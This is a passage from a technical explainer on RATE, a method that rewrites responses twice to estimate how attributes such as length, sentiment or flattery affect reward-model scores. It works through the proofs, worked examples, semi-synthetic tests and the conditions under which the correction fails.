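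A rewriter can also pass the test without being faithful. One film review calls *Such a Long Journey* well crafted but complains that the story is a jumble of subplots. Two rewrites turned the jumble into "a rich tapestry of subplots" and a cautious recommendation into an enthusiastic one, but the review's ArmoRM score only moved from 0.1127 to 0.1131. The test would also miss any unintended change that the second rewrite undoes. If a rewriter added exclamation marks to every positive version and deleted them from every negative one, the original scores might return after the second rewrite, even though the marks would have affected every comparison between an original and its first rewrite.

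### Automatic checks on the text

Most automatic checks compare the texts without using the reward scores. Reber and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Fryer and colleagues, who rated rewrites for fluency, presence of the attribute, and similarity to the original in label and meaning.

Researchers usually check the attribute by running a classifier on the rewrite, such as a sentiment classifier that should now label the review as positive. This catches rewrites that changed the attribute too little, but it doesn't detect changes in typos or length. The classifier may also be wrong. The one that Kaushik and colleagues trained on unedited film reviews mislabelled almost half of the carefully revised ones, so it would have rejected many good edits.

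Similarity checks usually use a language model to turn each text into a vector, then measure how close the two vectors are. *reWordBench*, a robustness test for reward models described by Srivastava and colleagues, applies such a check to passages translated from English to Spanish and back, which makes sense because those edits should preserve meaning. But a change of sentiment or helpfulness is supposed to alter the meaning, so a similarity threshold may reject the rewrites that worked best. It also accepts unrequested spelling corrections and smoother prose, because these barely affect the meaning.

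*Edit distance* is the number of characters or words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. It roughly measures how much the rewriter changed, but a small edit can change the reward score more than a large one. In one HH-RLHF sample, GPT-4o added two letters to call six vegetables and herbs "unpopular choices" instead of "popular choices", and the ArmoRM score fell by 0.019. In another, GPT-4o reworded most of the opening of a reply to a sick user, and the score rose by only 0.0005.

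*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits responses by fixed rules instead of rewriting them freely, to test during training whether a reward model relies on superficial cues. The edits include stripping out headings and bullet points, deleting repeated sentences, and replacing flattering phrases with neutral ones. An edited response must differ from the original but share at least 55% of its tokens (words or parts of words). The threshold is 75% for code and 85% for mathematics, where a small slip can make an answer wrong. Edits to code and mathematics must also keep every number.

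These checks take little compute and are easy to reproduce, but they measure overlap in wording. The "unpopular choices" edit keeps nine of the sentence's ten words, so it would pass even the threshold for mathematics. On film reviews, the number rule would accept the earlier rewrite that gives a 2 to the best of movies and reject a coherent one that gives a 9. Liu and colleagues sensibly confine that rule to mathematics and code. They also acknowledge that an edit can pass every check and still remove useful information or leave the superficial cue in place. Rules this simple also could not make a response more helpful.

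Any check that discards rewrites also changes which responses the estimate describes. To prepare training data for one reward model, He and colleagues sampled 500 pairs of responses for each of six suspect behaviours. They used a second call to GPT-4o to check that only the rewritten response showed the behaviour and that the other response was still better. This check and a length filter left 775 pairs, about a quarter of the total. The loss matters little for training data, but an effect estimate filtered as strictly would be an average over the responses that are easiest to edit, which may not be the ones the analyst wanted to study.

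### Does anchoring the edit help?

He et al. compared their anchored procedure with two alternatives on 50 pairs of responses. In the direct version, the rewriter was given the behaviour to add or remove but no evidence phrases. In the random version, it made an edit without being given any behaviour. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, wrote all the rewrites. Two models rated each rewrite from 1 to 10, where 10 means a minimal edit that adds or removes the behaviour and preserves the rest. These are the mean ratings.

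| Procedure | Adding, rated by GPT-5-mini | Adding, rated by GPT-4.1-mini | Removing, rated by GPT-5-mini | Removing, rated by GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.17 | 3.33 | 1.82 | 4.21 |
| Direct | 9.38 | 9.44 | 7.97 | 8.43 |
| Evidence-guided | 9.60 | 9.49 | 9.32 | 9.19 |

For additions, the phrases made almost no difference, but for removals the direct procedure scored about a point lower than the guided one. This is plausible, since a behaviour can be spread over several sentences and the rewriter has to find them all. Some of the gain may arise because the guided procedure skipped behaviours that don't distinguish the two responses, while the direct procedure had to attempt them. GPT-5-mini was also grading its own work, although GPT-4.1-mini ranked the procedures in the same order.

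The random version is a weak baseline. It was unlikely to add the target behaviour without being told what it was, so it would have earned a low rating even if it had preserved every other word. Because the rating combines success and preservation, it can't show how much unrelated text the rewriter changed.

He and colleagues print three examples from this evaluation, and each contains at least one off-target change, which suggests that such changes can occur despite high ratings. In the first, the rewriter was supposed to add a mention of the source to the answer "FM system". It produced "According to the statement, FM systems", correcting the singular to match the question, although its instructions forbade corrections. In the second, the rewriter had to stop a response from opening with its direct answer, that cattle cannot fly. It moved the answer after the explanation, but also changed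 "wings or" to "wings and" in the explanation.

In the third example, a user asks why waves are always on land, and the behaviour being tested is inviting the user to say which type of wave they mean. The weaker response ended with an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon. The rewriter replaced that question with the invitation, and the reward rose by 2.5 points. Deleting a similar invitation from the stronger response, with no other change, lowered the reward by only 0.3. Perhaps the invitation helps a poor answer more than a good one, or perhaps most of the 2.5 points came from removing the question about the moon.

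## How does rewriting twice remove the rewriter's artifacts?

To cancel such off-target changes, RATE compares two rewrites rather than comparing a rewrite with the original response. GPT-4o rewrites the response to change the attribute, then rewrites the result to change it back. Reber and colleagues call it surprising that the solution is to introduce "more noise".

### The two estimators

For each response $y^i$ with label $w^i$, let $a^i$ be the rewrite with the opposite value of the attribute, and let $b^i$ be the rewrite of $a^i$ that restores the original value:

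$$a^i = \mathrm{Re}(y^i, 1-w^i), \qquad b^i = \mathrm{Re}(a^i, w^i).$$

The single-rewrite estimator compares each response with $a^i$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\hat{\tau}^{\text{single}}_{\text{ATT}} &= \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w^i=1}\big[R(x^i,y^i) - R(x^i,a^i)\big]\\
\hat{\tau}^{\text{single}}_{\text{ATU}} &= \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w^i=0}\big[R(x^i,a^i) - R(x^i,y^i)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The double-rewrite estimator has the same form, with $b^i$ in place of $y^i$:

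$$\begin{aligned}
\hat{\tau}^{\text{RATE}}_{\text{ATT}} &= \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w^i=1}\big[R(x^i,b^i) - R(x^i,a^i)\big]\\
\hat{\tau}^{\text{RATE}}_{\text{ATU}} &= \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w^i=0}\big[R(x^i,a^i) - R(x^i,b^i)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

Each bracket is the score with the attribute minus the score without it. For both estimators, the ATE is the average of the ATT and the ATU, weighted by $n_1$ and $n_0$.

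In practice, the analyst runs RATE as follows:

1. Label each response for the attribute, using a classifier if the dataset has no labels.
2. Ask the rewriter to give each response the opposite value.
3. Give the rewriter its own output and ask it to restore the original value.
4. Score both rewrites as answers to the original prompt.
5. Subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it.
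6. Average these differences separately over the responses that started with the attribute and those that started without it, then combine the two averages.

The calculation doesn't use the original's score. The original only supplies the content and determines which average the pair belongs to. An analyst who has run RATE therefore only needs to score the originals to get the single-rewrite estimate as well.

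Reber and colleagues use one template for both rewrites and change only the target value, for example from "longer" to "shorter". *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a later study of biases in preference models, uses a separately worded instruction for each rewrite. The rewriter first makes a response more agreeable to the user, then follows a "re-rewrite" instruction to remove language that validates the user's perspective. Separate wording makes each edit more precise, but it may also lead the rewriter to make different off-target changes in the two rewrites.

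### A review with typos

Reber and colleagues illustrated the correction using whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect reward. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel and scored every version with FsfairX.

| Version | Opening | $W$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr…" | 1 | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | "Great to see some of my favorite stars…" | 0 | −5.6 |
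| Rewrite of the rewrite | "It was great to see some of my favorite stars…" | 1 | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite difference is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which looks like a heavy penalty for starting with a vowel. The double-rewrite difference is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. GPT-4o corrected the typos on the first pass, so they lower the original's reward but appear in neither rewrite.

The "My girlfriend" review from earlier has no added typos. Its three versions score −5.2, −5.2 and −5.1. The single-rewrite difference is therefore 0 and the double-rewrite difference is −0.1, so the second rewrite only added a little noise for this review.

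RATE also gives the correct effect of zero for the 200 invented film reviews from earlier, where a single rewrite gave 0.5. With two rewrites, both texts in every pair are clean and score 6.

The correction can also enlarge an estimated effect. ArmoRM scores the ELI5 response "When was the last time you compared an Orc IRL to WoW?" at 0.14. GPT-4o's longer version spells out both abbreviations and adds padding such as "the last occasion on which", and it scores 0.12. When that version is shortened again, the abbreviations stay spelled out and the score is 0.16. The estimated effect of length is therefore −0.02 with a single rewrite (0.12 − 0.14) and −0.04 with RATE (0.12 − 0.16). Spelling out the abbreviations may have raised the longer version's score and offset part of the penalty for padding. This is a single example, which Reber and colleagues chose by hand.

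### Why the artifacts cancel on average

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. They write a response as $Y(W, Z, \xi)$, where $W$ is the attribute, $Z$ is the other properties that the rewriter leaves alone, such as topic and language, and $\xi$ is the other properties that it may change, such as spelling and punctuation. In one of their samples, GPT-4o removed HTML tags from a film review while shortening it, so the tags belong to $\xi$.

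One assumption concerns the rewriter. Whatever text it receives, and whichever value $w$ the analyst requests, the off-target properties of its output come from the same distribution, $P_{\text{Re}}$:

$$\mathrm{Re}\big(Y(W,Z,\xi),\, w\big) \overset{d}{=} Y(w, Z, \tilde{\xi}), \qquad \tilde{\xi} \sim P_{\text{Re}}.$$

The off-target changes therefore can't depend on the direction of the rewrite. If GPT-4o writes in a slightly formal style when it lengthens an answer, it must write in the same style when it shortens one. The equation also implies that the rewriter always succeeds in changing the attribute.

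The other assumption concerns the reward model. Its score must be a sum of two parts, $g$ and $h$, with the changeable properties in a part of their own:

$$R(X,Y) = g(X,W,Z) + h(X,\xi).$$

A typo must then lower the score by the same number of points in a positive review as in a negative one. The assumption still allows the attribute to interact with the topic, since $W$ and $Z$ are in the same part. For example, lists may raise the score of a packing guide and lower the score of a condolence letter.

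Now take one response $y$ that has the attribute. The assumption about the rewriter lets us write out both rewrites:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,b) - R(x,a)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y(1,z,\xi_b)) - R(x, y(0,z,\xi_a))\big],$$

where $\xi_a$ and $\xi_b$ are draws from $P_{\text{Re}}$. The prompt and $z$ are the same on both sides. Additivity then splits each score into its two parts:

$$= g(x,1,z) - g(x,0,z) + \mathbb{E}[h(x,\xi_b)] - \mathbb{E}[h(x,\xi_a)].$$

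Since $\xi_a$ and $\xi_b$ have the same distribution, the last two terms are equal and cancel:

$$= g(x,1,z) - g(x,0,z).$$

It remains to show that this is the true effect for the response. The original and its counterfactual share the same $\xi$, typos included, so we can add $h(x,\xi)$ to both terms without changing the difference:

$$= \big[g(x,1,z) + h(x,\xi)\big] - \big[g(x,0,z) + h(x,\xi)\big] = R(x,y(1)) - R(x,y(0)).$$

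Averaging over all responses with the attribute gives the ATT. Repeating the same steps with 0 and 1 swapped gives the ATU. The ATE is the average of the two, weighted by the shares of responses with and without the attribute. The estimators are therefore *unbiased*, meaning that their errors average to zero over repeated samples. By the law of large numbers, they are also *consistent*, meaning that they approach the true values as the number of responses grows.

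The same calculation shows the error from rewriting only once. Using $R(x,y)$ instead of $R(x,b)$ leaves $h(x,\xi) - \mathbb{E}[h(x,\xi_a)]$ in the result. This is the reward for the original's spelling and formatting minus the average reward for the rewriter's.

The proof doesn't need the full assumptions. The cancellation only requires the changeable properties to contribute the same amount to the reward on average in $a$ and in $b$, and the two draws don't have to be independent. This matters because rewriters don't overwrite everything. In the long review mentioned earlier, where GPT-4o corrected only the first sentence, the original, the rewrite and the rewrite of the rewrite score 0.0520, 0.0618 and 0.0620 under ArmoRM. The spelling of the output clearly depended on the spelling of the input, which the assumption rules out. But the remaining typos are in both rewrites, so they cancel.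 The estimated effect of starting with a vowel is −0.0098 by the single rewrite and 0.0002 by RATE. Other departures from the assumptions do bias RATE.

### How far off is a single rewrite?

Suppose the first rewrite adds the same amount $d$ to every score, on top of the attribute's effect. For example, $d$ would be positive if the rewriter polished every response and the reward model gave polished text higher scores. In the notation used earlier, $d$ is the mean rewrite error.

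For responses that have the attribute, the rewrite is the version without it. Its score is too high by $d$ and we subtract it, so the estimate comes out too low. For responses that lack the attribute, the rewrite is the version with it, and the estimate comes out too high:

$$\hat{\tau}^{\text{single}}_{\text{ATT}} \to \text{ATT} - d, \qquad \hat{\tau}^{\text{single}}_{\text{ATU}} \to \text{ATU} + d.$$

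If $p$ is the share of responses with the attribute, the error in the ATE is

$$-p\,d + (1-p)\,d = (1-2p)\,d.$$

If an attribute raises every score by 0.2 and the rewriter has $d = 0.5$, the single-rewrite ATT is −0.3 and the ATU is 0.7. The attribute then seems to lower the scores of responses that have it and raise the scores of those that don't, although its true effect is the same for all of them. The estimated ATE is correct, at 0.2, when $p = 0.5$, but when $p = 0.8$ it is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, which has the wrong sign.

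It might seem that an analyst who only needs the ATE could balance the dataset and skip the second rewrite. That works only if $d$ is the same for both groups. Let $d_1$ be the mean error when the rewriter starts from responses with the attribute, and $d_0$ the mean error when it starts from responses without it. The error in the ATE is then

$$(1-p)\,d_0 - p\,d_1,$$

which equals $(d_0 - d_1)/2$ when $p$ is one half. In the invented film reviews, the rewriter had more typos to correct in the negative reviews, so $d_0$ was 1.2 and $d_1$ was 0.2. The groups were the same size, and the single-rewrite estimate was still off by (1.2 − 0.2)/2 = 0.5. Typos were correlated with sentiment in the originals, so the gain from correcting them was too. Balancing the groups does nothing about that correlation.

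Nobody can measure $d_0$ or $d_1$ directly, but the analyst can measure the error in $b$. A perfect rewriter would turn $a$ back into the original, so $b$ should score the same as $y$, and the analyst has both texts. We can write the double-rewrite difference for a response with the attribute as

$$R(x,b) - R(x,a) = \big[R(x,y) - R(x,a)\big] + \big[R(x,b) - R(x,y)\big].$$

The first bracket is the single-rewrite difference, and the second is the measurable error in $b$. RATE corrects the single-rewrite difference by using the error in $b$ as a substitute for the error in $a$, which we can't measure. The correction is exact when the two errors are equal on average, and it removes most of the bias when they are only similar. In their plain-language summary, Reber and colleagues make the more modest claim that rewriting twice "helps reduce potential measurement errors".

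### Eight answers from ELI5

For the length attribute, Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen ELI5 answers with the ArmoRM scores of all three versions, which is enough to calculate both estimates by hand.

| Topic of the answer | $W$ | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of rewrite | Single | Double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person shooters | 0 | 0.11672 | 0.15462 | 0.14736 | +0.03790 | +0.00726 |
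| Solid-state drives | 0 | 0.13385 | 0.17354 | 0.16327 | +0.03969 | +0.01027 |
| Foil in the sun | 0 | 0.07861 | 0.09543 | 0.10411 | +0.01682 | −0.00868 |
| Industrialisation | 0 | 0.10642 | 0.12827 | 0.12078 | +0.02185 | +0.00749 |
| Baseball and cricket | 1 | 0.14019 | 0.13259 | 0.12511 | +0.00760 | −0.00748 |
| Gravity | 1 | 0.07939 | 0.07770 | 0.08309 | +0.00169 | +0.00539 |
| The website Digg | 1 | 0.13708 | 0.11329 | 0.10987 | +0.02379 | −0.00342 |
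| Nuking a hurricane | 1 | 0.13520 | 0.13426 | 0.13970 | +0.00094 | +0.00544 |
| **Mean** | | | | | **+0.0188** | **+0.0020** |

The single-rewrite estimate of length's effect on the score is positive in all eight cases and averages 0.0188. That is sizeable, given that the originals' scores only range from 0.079 to 0.140. The average RATE estimate is about a tenth as large, and three of the eight differences are negative. Naively comparing the long originals with the short ones gives 0.0141.

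Half of these answers are long, so an offset common to all of them would have cancelled in the single-rewrite estimate, but the offset differs between short and long answers. Between the original and the rewrite of the rewrite, the short answers gained 0.0250 on average and the long answers lost 0.0085. Half the difference between these figures is 0.0168, which equals the gap between the single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates.

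The gain in the short answers is easy to understand. The one about shooters begins without a capital letter and mentions "the days of wolfenstein and quake", and GPT-4o turned it into tidy prose. The loss in the long answers is harder to explain. Perhaps GPT-4o cut details when it shortened them and couldn't restore the details afterwards, in which case some of the correction is a mistake.

These eight answers illustrate the arithmetic but are too few to show whether length affects ArmoRM's score. The 95% confidence interval for the double-rewrite mean runs from roughly −0.004 to 0.008, which includes zero.

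The offset can also be negative. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite ten HelpSteer responses to be more complex, then simple again. All ten started out simple, so they give an estimate of the ATU. The average is −0.0008 with a single rewrite and +0.0062 with a double rewrite. The originals scored 0.0070 higher on average than the twice-rewritten versions, so what may be a small positive effect of complexity doesn't show up in the single-rewrite average.

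### Tests with planted correlations

Nobody knows the true effect of an attribute on a real reward model's scores, so an estimator can't be checked against it. Reber and colleagues instead ran three *semi-synthetic tests*, in which they took real text, introduced a correlation between the attribute and some other property, and strengthened it step by step. A good estimator's results should stay the same as the correlation grows, and in two of the tests they should also be close to zero.

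The review with typos comes from the first of these tests. Reber and colleagues added typos only to the IMDB reviews that start with a vowel, and varied the percentage of words affected. They scored the reviews with FsfairX, using the prompt "Write a movie review: ". FsfairX was likely to penalise typos, but there was no reason for its scores to depend on a review's first letter, so the effect of starting with a vowel should stay near zero however many typos there were.

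RATE's estimate stayed near zero, while the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the typos increased. The offset formula predicts this, because $d_1$ grows with the number of typos that GPT-4o corrects while $d_0$ stays small. The ten samples Reber and colleagues print from this experiment, with ArmoRM scores, follow the same pattern. For the three reviews that started with a vowel, the average effect is −0.0208 by the single rewrite and 0.0001 by RATE. For the seven that started with a consonant, the two estimates are much closer, at 0.0025 and 0.0017.

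This is strong evidence that the correction works for the kind of error it was designed for, but the test is a favourable one. Once GPT-4o has fixed a typo, the second pass has nothing left to fix, so the two rewrites are almost guaranteed to match in spelling. Changing the first word of a review also leaves the rest of the text unchanged, unlike changing its helpfulness.

To test length, Reber and colleagues used a sentiment classifier instead of a reward model. The classifier is based on DistilBERT, a small language model, and like a reward model it takes a text and returns a number. It should respond to a review's sentiment and not its length, unless the two were strongly correlated in its own training data. Reber and colleagues sorted IMDB reviews into four groups and drew eleven datasets of about 9,150 reviews each, with the correlation between length and sentiment increasing from one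 dataset to the next.

| Correlation | Long positive | Short positive | Long negative | Short negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,287 | 2,287 | 2,287 | 2,287 |
| Halfway | 3,430 | 1,143 | 1,143 | 3,430 |
| Complete | 4,574 | 0 | 0 | 4,574 |

Half of the reviews in every dataset are positive and half are long. A true effect can change with the dataset, as the earlier example of lists showed, but with the overall mix of sentiment held fixed, there is much less reason for the effect of length to change, even if that effect isn't exactly zero.

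The naive estimate rose steeply with the correlation, as expected, because in the last dataset it compares positive reviews with negative ones. The RATE estimate stayed near zero throughout. The single-rewrite estimate was also near zero, but it fell gradually as the correlation grew.

Reber and colleagues don't explain the drift, but its direction would be consistent with GPT-4o's rewrites expressing opinions more clearly than the originals. This would raise the classifier's score for positive reviews and lower it for negative ones. When length and sentiment are uncorrelated, long and short reviews contain the same mix of sentiment, so these shifts cancel. When they are completely correlated, every long review is positive and every short one is negative, so $d_1$ is positive, $d_0$ is negative, and $(d_0 - d_1)/2$ pulls the estimate below zero.

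The remaining test used ArmoRM and 5,148 HelpSteer responses, selected to create increasingly strong correlations between helpfulness and complexity. The first dataset had 1,287 responses for each combination of helpful or unhelpful and complex or simple. The last had only helpful complex responses and unhelpful simple ones. Nobody knows the true effect on ArmoRM's score, so this test can only show whether an estimate stays constant as the correlation changes. The naive estimate changed greatly as the correlation grew, while RATE's hardly changed.

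A single rewrite did almost as well as RATE in both the DistilBERT and the HelpSteer test, so most of the improvement over the naive comparison came from the first rewrite. But both tests used equally sized groups with and without the attribute, which removes any common offset from the single-rewrite ATE. The difference between one rewrite and two would probably have been larger if Reber and colleagues had used unbalanced groups or reported the ATT and ATU separately.

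The main evidence for the second rewrite is thus the typo test, in which the rewriter improved one group much more than the other. An analyst can check for this by scoring the originals along with the two rewrites. If the rewrites of rewrites score about the same as the originals in both groups, the single-rewrite estimator and RATE will agree. If the scores shift a lot in either group, the single-rewrite ATT or ATU differs from RATE's by exactly the size of that shift.

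## When does rewriting twice give the wrong answer?

If the originals and the rewrites of rewrites score differently, the single-rewrite estimator and RATE give different estimates, but the analyst can't tell from the difference which is closer to the truth. Reber and colleagues call their two assumptions "merely sufficient conditions", meant to prove that the method can work in some situation. They don't calculate the error when the assumptions fail. The bias formulas below aren't in their paper, but can be derived from its definitions in a few lines.

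As of October 2026, nobody seems to have tested the assumptions directly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses RATE to build its response pairs and assumes the correction works. He et al. criticise methods like RATE for making the analyst choose the attributes in advance, but not for bias.

### Artifacts that depend on the direction

RATE needs the off-target changes to be worth the same in both rewrites. Suppose instead that they add $\alpha_1$ to the score, on average, when the rewriter aims for $W=1$, and $\alpha_0$ when it aims for $W=0$. If a response starts with the attribute, its rewrite $a$ carries $\alpha_0$ and the rewrite of the rewrite, $b$, carries $\alpha_1$. If it starts without the attribute, the two are swapped, but so is the order of subtraction. With $\tau$ for the true effect, both cases give

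$$\tau + \alpha_1 - \alpha_0.$$

The ATT, ATU and ATE are therefore all off by $\alpha_1 - \alpha_0$. If the true effect is 0.2, with $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_0 = 0.4$, RATE returns −0.1 for all three. Collecting more data or balancing the dataset would not remove this error.

Length is likely to have this problem, because a rewriter must add content to lengthen a text but only has to delete content to shorten it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* illustrates length bias with a sentence saying that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds "at least 30 minutes daily" and a mention of cortisol. If the reward model favours specific claims, $\alpha_1$ includes the reward for these additions. That is a bias if the analyst wants the effect of length alone, but not if they want the combined effect of length and the detail that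 comes with it.

The ratings that He and colleagues collected also suggest that rewriters are better at adding a behaviour than removing one. Without evidence phrases, removals scored at least a point lower than additions. The ratings measure editing quality, so they don't show how large $\alpha_1 - \alpha_0$ is in reward.

### A second pass that polishes further

A rewriter may also improve a text a little more each time. Suppose the second pass adds $e$ to the score, whichever direction it goes in. Then $b$ is too high by $e$ relative to $a$. RATE subtracts $a$ from $b$ for responses that had the attribute and $b$ from $a$ for the rest, so it converges to

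$$\text{ATT} + e, \qquad \text{ATU} - e, \qquad \text{ATE} + (2p-1)\,e,$$

where $p$ is again the share of responses with the attribute. With a true effect of 0.2 for every response, $e = 0.1$ and $p = 0.8$, the three estimates are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.26. At $p = 0.5$ the error in the ATE disappears, but the other two errors don't.

The single-rewrite estimator has errors of $-d$ in the ATT and $+d$ in the ATU, where $d$ is the amount the first pass added to the score. Rewriting twice therefore reduces the error only if the second pass changes the score less than the first did. This condition clearly holds for typos, since a rewriter can correct each one only once, but it is less certain for style, which a rewriter can keep smoothing.

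The ELI5 answer about foil in the sun shows how this might happen. The original says that foil will "definitely keep them form heating". When GPT-4o lengthened the answer, it corrected "form" to "from" but left the rest of the opening unchanged. When it shortened the answer again, it rewrote the whole sentence, and the ArmoRM score rose from 0.095 to 0.104. RATE counts the rise as a penalty for length, although some of it may come from the better wording.

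The vowel test gives a rough idea of the size of $e$, because its attribute should have no effect on reward. In the ten samples that Reber and colleagues print, the second rewrite scores 0.0012 lower than the first on average, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few reviews. But GPT-4o needs to change little else in a review when it changes the first word.

The design of *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* makes this error harder to avoid. In every pair, the first rewrite amplifies the bias and the second removes it. Extra polish from the second rewrite would therefore always favour the unbiased version, and the measured preference for the bias would be too low.

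### Content that doesn't come back

RATE also requires the second rewrite to restore the attribute. It often can't if the first rewrite deleted information, because the rewriter is given only what is left. In three of the HelpSteer examples that Reber and colleagues print, GPT-4o makes a helpful response less helpful and then tries to make it helpful again. The scores are from ArmoRM.

| Original | Less helpful | Helpful again | Single | Double |
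|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five hit songs with chart positions (0.102) | "Here are some songs from the 2000s." (0.059) | The same sentence, more politely, with no songs (0.068) | +0.043 | +0.009 |
| Summary of treatments for anxiety (0.164) | "There are pills and talking." (0.047) | A request for more details about the pills (0.040) | +0.117 | −0.007 |
| Summary of British Columbia's plans for clock changes (0.156) | A blunter summary (0.112) | A reply thanking the user for their thoughts (0.087) | +0.044 | −0.025 |

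In each row, RATE compares two unhelpful texts and finds little or no benefit from helpfulness. The problem extends beyond these rows. The last two come from a random sample of eight responses, seven of which started out helpful. Averaged over those seven, the effect of helpfulness is 0.038 by the single rewrite and −0.0002 by RATE. Seven responses are too few to determine the size of the effect, but the single-rewrite figure is probably closer to the truth here, because the second rewrites plainly don't do what the instruction asked.

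Showing the rewriter the original during the second pass wouldn't solve this. It could copy the original back, typos included, in which case RATE would become the single-rewrite estimator. Showing it the user's prompt is safer. GPT-4o could then list some songs, though not necessarily the same ones.

### Artifacts that interact with the attribute

The proof for RATE assumes that a typo lowers the score by the same number of points in every text. Suppose instead that good structure helps an answer without typos more than one with them, perhaps because typos already make an answer look poor. Here are some invented scores.

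| | Well structured | Badly structured | Effect of structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Text with typos | 4.5 | 4 | 0.5 |

Suppose structure adds 0.5 to the reward when a response contains typos and 2 when it doesn't. If 60% of the original responses contain typos, the true average effect is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1. The rewriter corrects the typos in both rewrites, so RATE compares two clean texts in every pair and returns 2. That is correct for the rewritten text but overstates the average effect for the original responses.

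The effect on rewritten text is sometimes more useful than the effect on the original text. A developer training a chatbot has little interest in how the reward model scores misspelled forum posts, because chatbots rarely misspell words. Starting from the chatbot's own answers would also make the originals and the rewrites more alike, so the two effects would probably be closer.

### When the label is wrong

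The label determines the direction of the first rewrite, so a wrong label can cause an error even if the rewriter follows every instruction. For example, the HH-RLHF answer about bouillabaisse, mentioned earlier, was neutral or mildly positive but labelled negative, so GPT-4o made it positive first and negative second. The table shows each estimator's result for this response, and the result it would have given with a positive label if GPT-4o had produced the same two texts in the opposite order.

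| Label | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single | Double | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (actual) | 0.10048 | 0.10231 | 0.05058 | 0.00183 | 0.05173 | ATU |
| Positive (hypothetical) | 0.10048 | 0.05058 | 0.10231 | 0.04990 | 0.05173 | ATT |

With the actual label, the RATE difference is 28 times the single-rewrite difference. The label causes this gap, because the two differences would be nearly equal if the same texts had the other label. An analyst might mistakenly attribute the gap to rewrite artifacts, the unrequested changes by GPT-4o that RATE is supposed to remove.

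RATE gives 0.05173 in both rows because it always compares a positive text with a negative one. This makes it less sensitive to wrong labels than the single-rewrite estimator, at least when the effect is similar for all responses. The figure is still misleading as part of the ATU, which should measure the effect of making the dataset's negative responses positive. For this response, that raised the score by only 0.002.

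One such response can dominate a small sample. Six of the ten HH-RLHF responses that Reber and colleagues print are labeled negative, and their average RATE difference is 0.0137. Without the bouillabaisse response, the average is 0.0061. Several of the other five don't look negative either, including a definition of open burning and some advice to try relaxation techniques.

The underlying problem is that $W=0$ can mean either "negative" or "not positive". If it means "not positive", the bouillabaisse response may be labeled correctly, but the second instruction should have specified a neutral text. If it means "negative", the response belongs in neither group. The analyst can let the classifier answer "neither" and drop those responses, as long as they report that the estimate covers only responses with a clear sentiment.

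### Tests that can expose a failure

Reber and colleagues suggest using semi-synthetic tests like theirs to check whether the errors cancel. If the estimate changes as the planted correlation grows, the rewriter is carrying the planted property into one rewrite more than the other.

A constant estimate can still be wrong, though, because the error $\alpha_1 - \alpha_0$ may be the same at every level of correlation. The analyst would notice this only if they knew the true effect, as with the vowels. The error from a second pass cancels in the ATE when the groups are of equal size, as they were in the length and helpfulness tests. Interactions cause a worse problem. In the invented example about structure, adding typos would lower the true effect while RATE stayed at 2, so the test would show perfect stability only because RATE would not reflect the drop.

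A *placebo rewrite* changes the wording of a text but not the attribute. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) showed why it can matter to compare against one in a related setting, language models' answers to medical questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers across 919 cases, but paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of gender bias. They also reanalysed a published study of how gender and writing style affect medical advice from two Llama models. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase, and all five concerned colourful language in the smaller model.

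The size of the placebo edit matters too. On one medical question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrases went from altering 5% of the tokens to altering 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore had each paraphrase alter about as many tokens as the edit they compared it with. To check that the test wasn't too strict, they swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The smaller model changed its answer 87% of the time, far more often than after a paraphrase.

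Their results don't apply directly to reward models because they mostly counted changes in either direction, which makes a model that reacts erratically to any edit look sensitive to everything. RATE averages signed differences, so erratic reactions mostly cancel out, which widens the confidence interval but adds no bias. RATE's analyst needs the mean change in score after a placebo, and can measure it by asking the rewriter to reword $a$ without changing the attribute, then scoring the result. If the score rises by 0.1 on average, $e$ is probably about 0.1, and the analyst can subtract that from the ATT and add it to the ATU.

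A placebo can't measure $\alpha_1 - \alpha_0$, because a rewriter that isn't asked to lengthen a text has no need to invent content. A placebo may also overstate $e$. Yang and colleagues warn that paraphrases don't always preserve meaning, and the reward may change because of a shift in meaning that RATE's second rewrite wouldn't have introduced.

A *third rewrite* is another way to detect further polish. Call it $c$. It has the same value of the attribute as $a$, but it has been through the rewriter two more times. Suppose a response starts with the attribute, the true effect is 0.2, and each pass after the first adds 0.1. If $a$ scores 4.0, then $b$ scores 4.3 and $c$ scores 4.2. The gap between $c$ and $a$ is twice the gain per pass, and comparing $b$ with the average of its two neighbours recovers the true effect:

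$$R(x,b) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[R(x,a) + R(x,c)\big] = 4.3 - 4.1 = 0.2.$$

The formula is exact only if every pass adds the same amount. If polishing stops after the second pass, the formula removes only half of the error. A third rewrite also can't reveal lost content. Once GPT-4o has deleted the five songs, they are missing from every later version, so $a$ and $c$ would probably score about the same and the test would not detect the loss.

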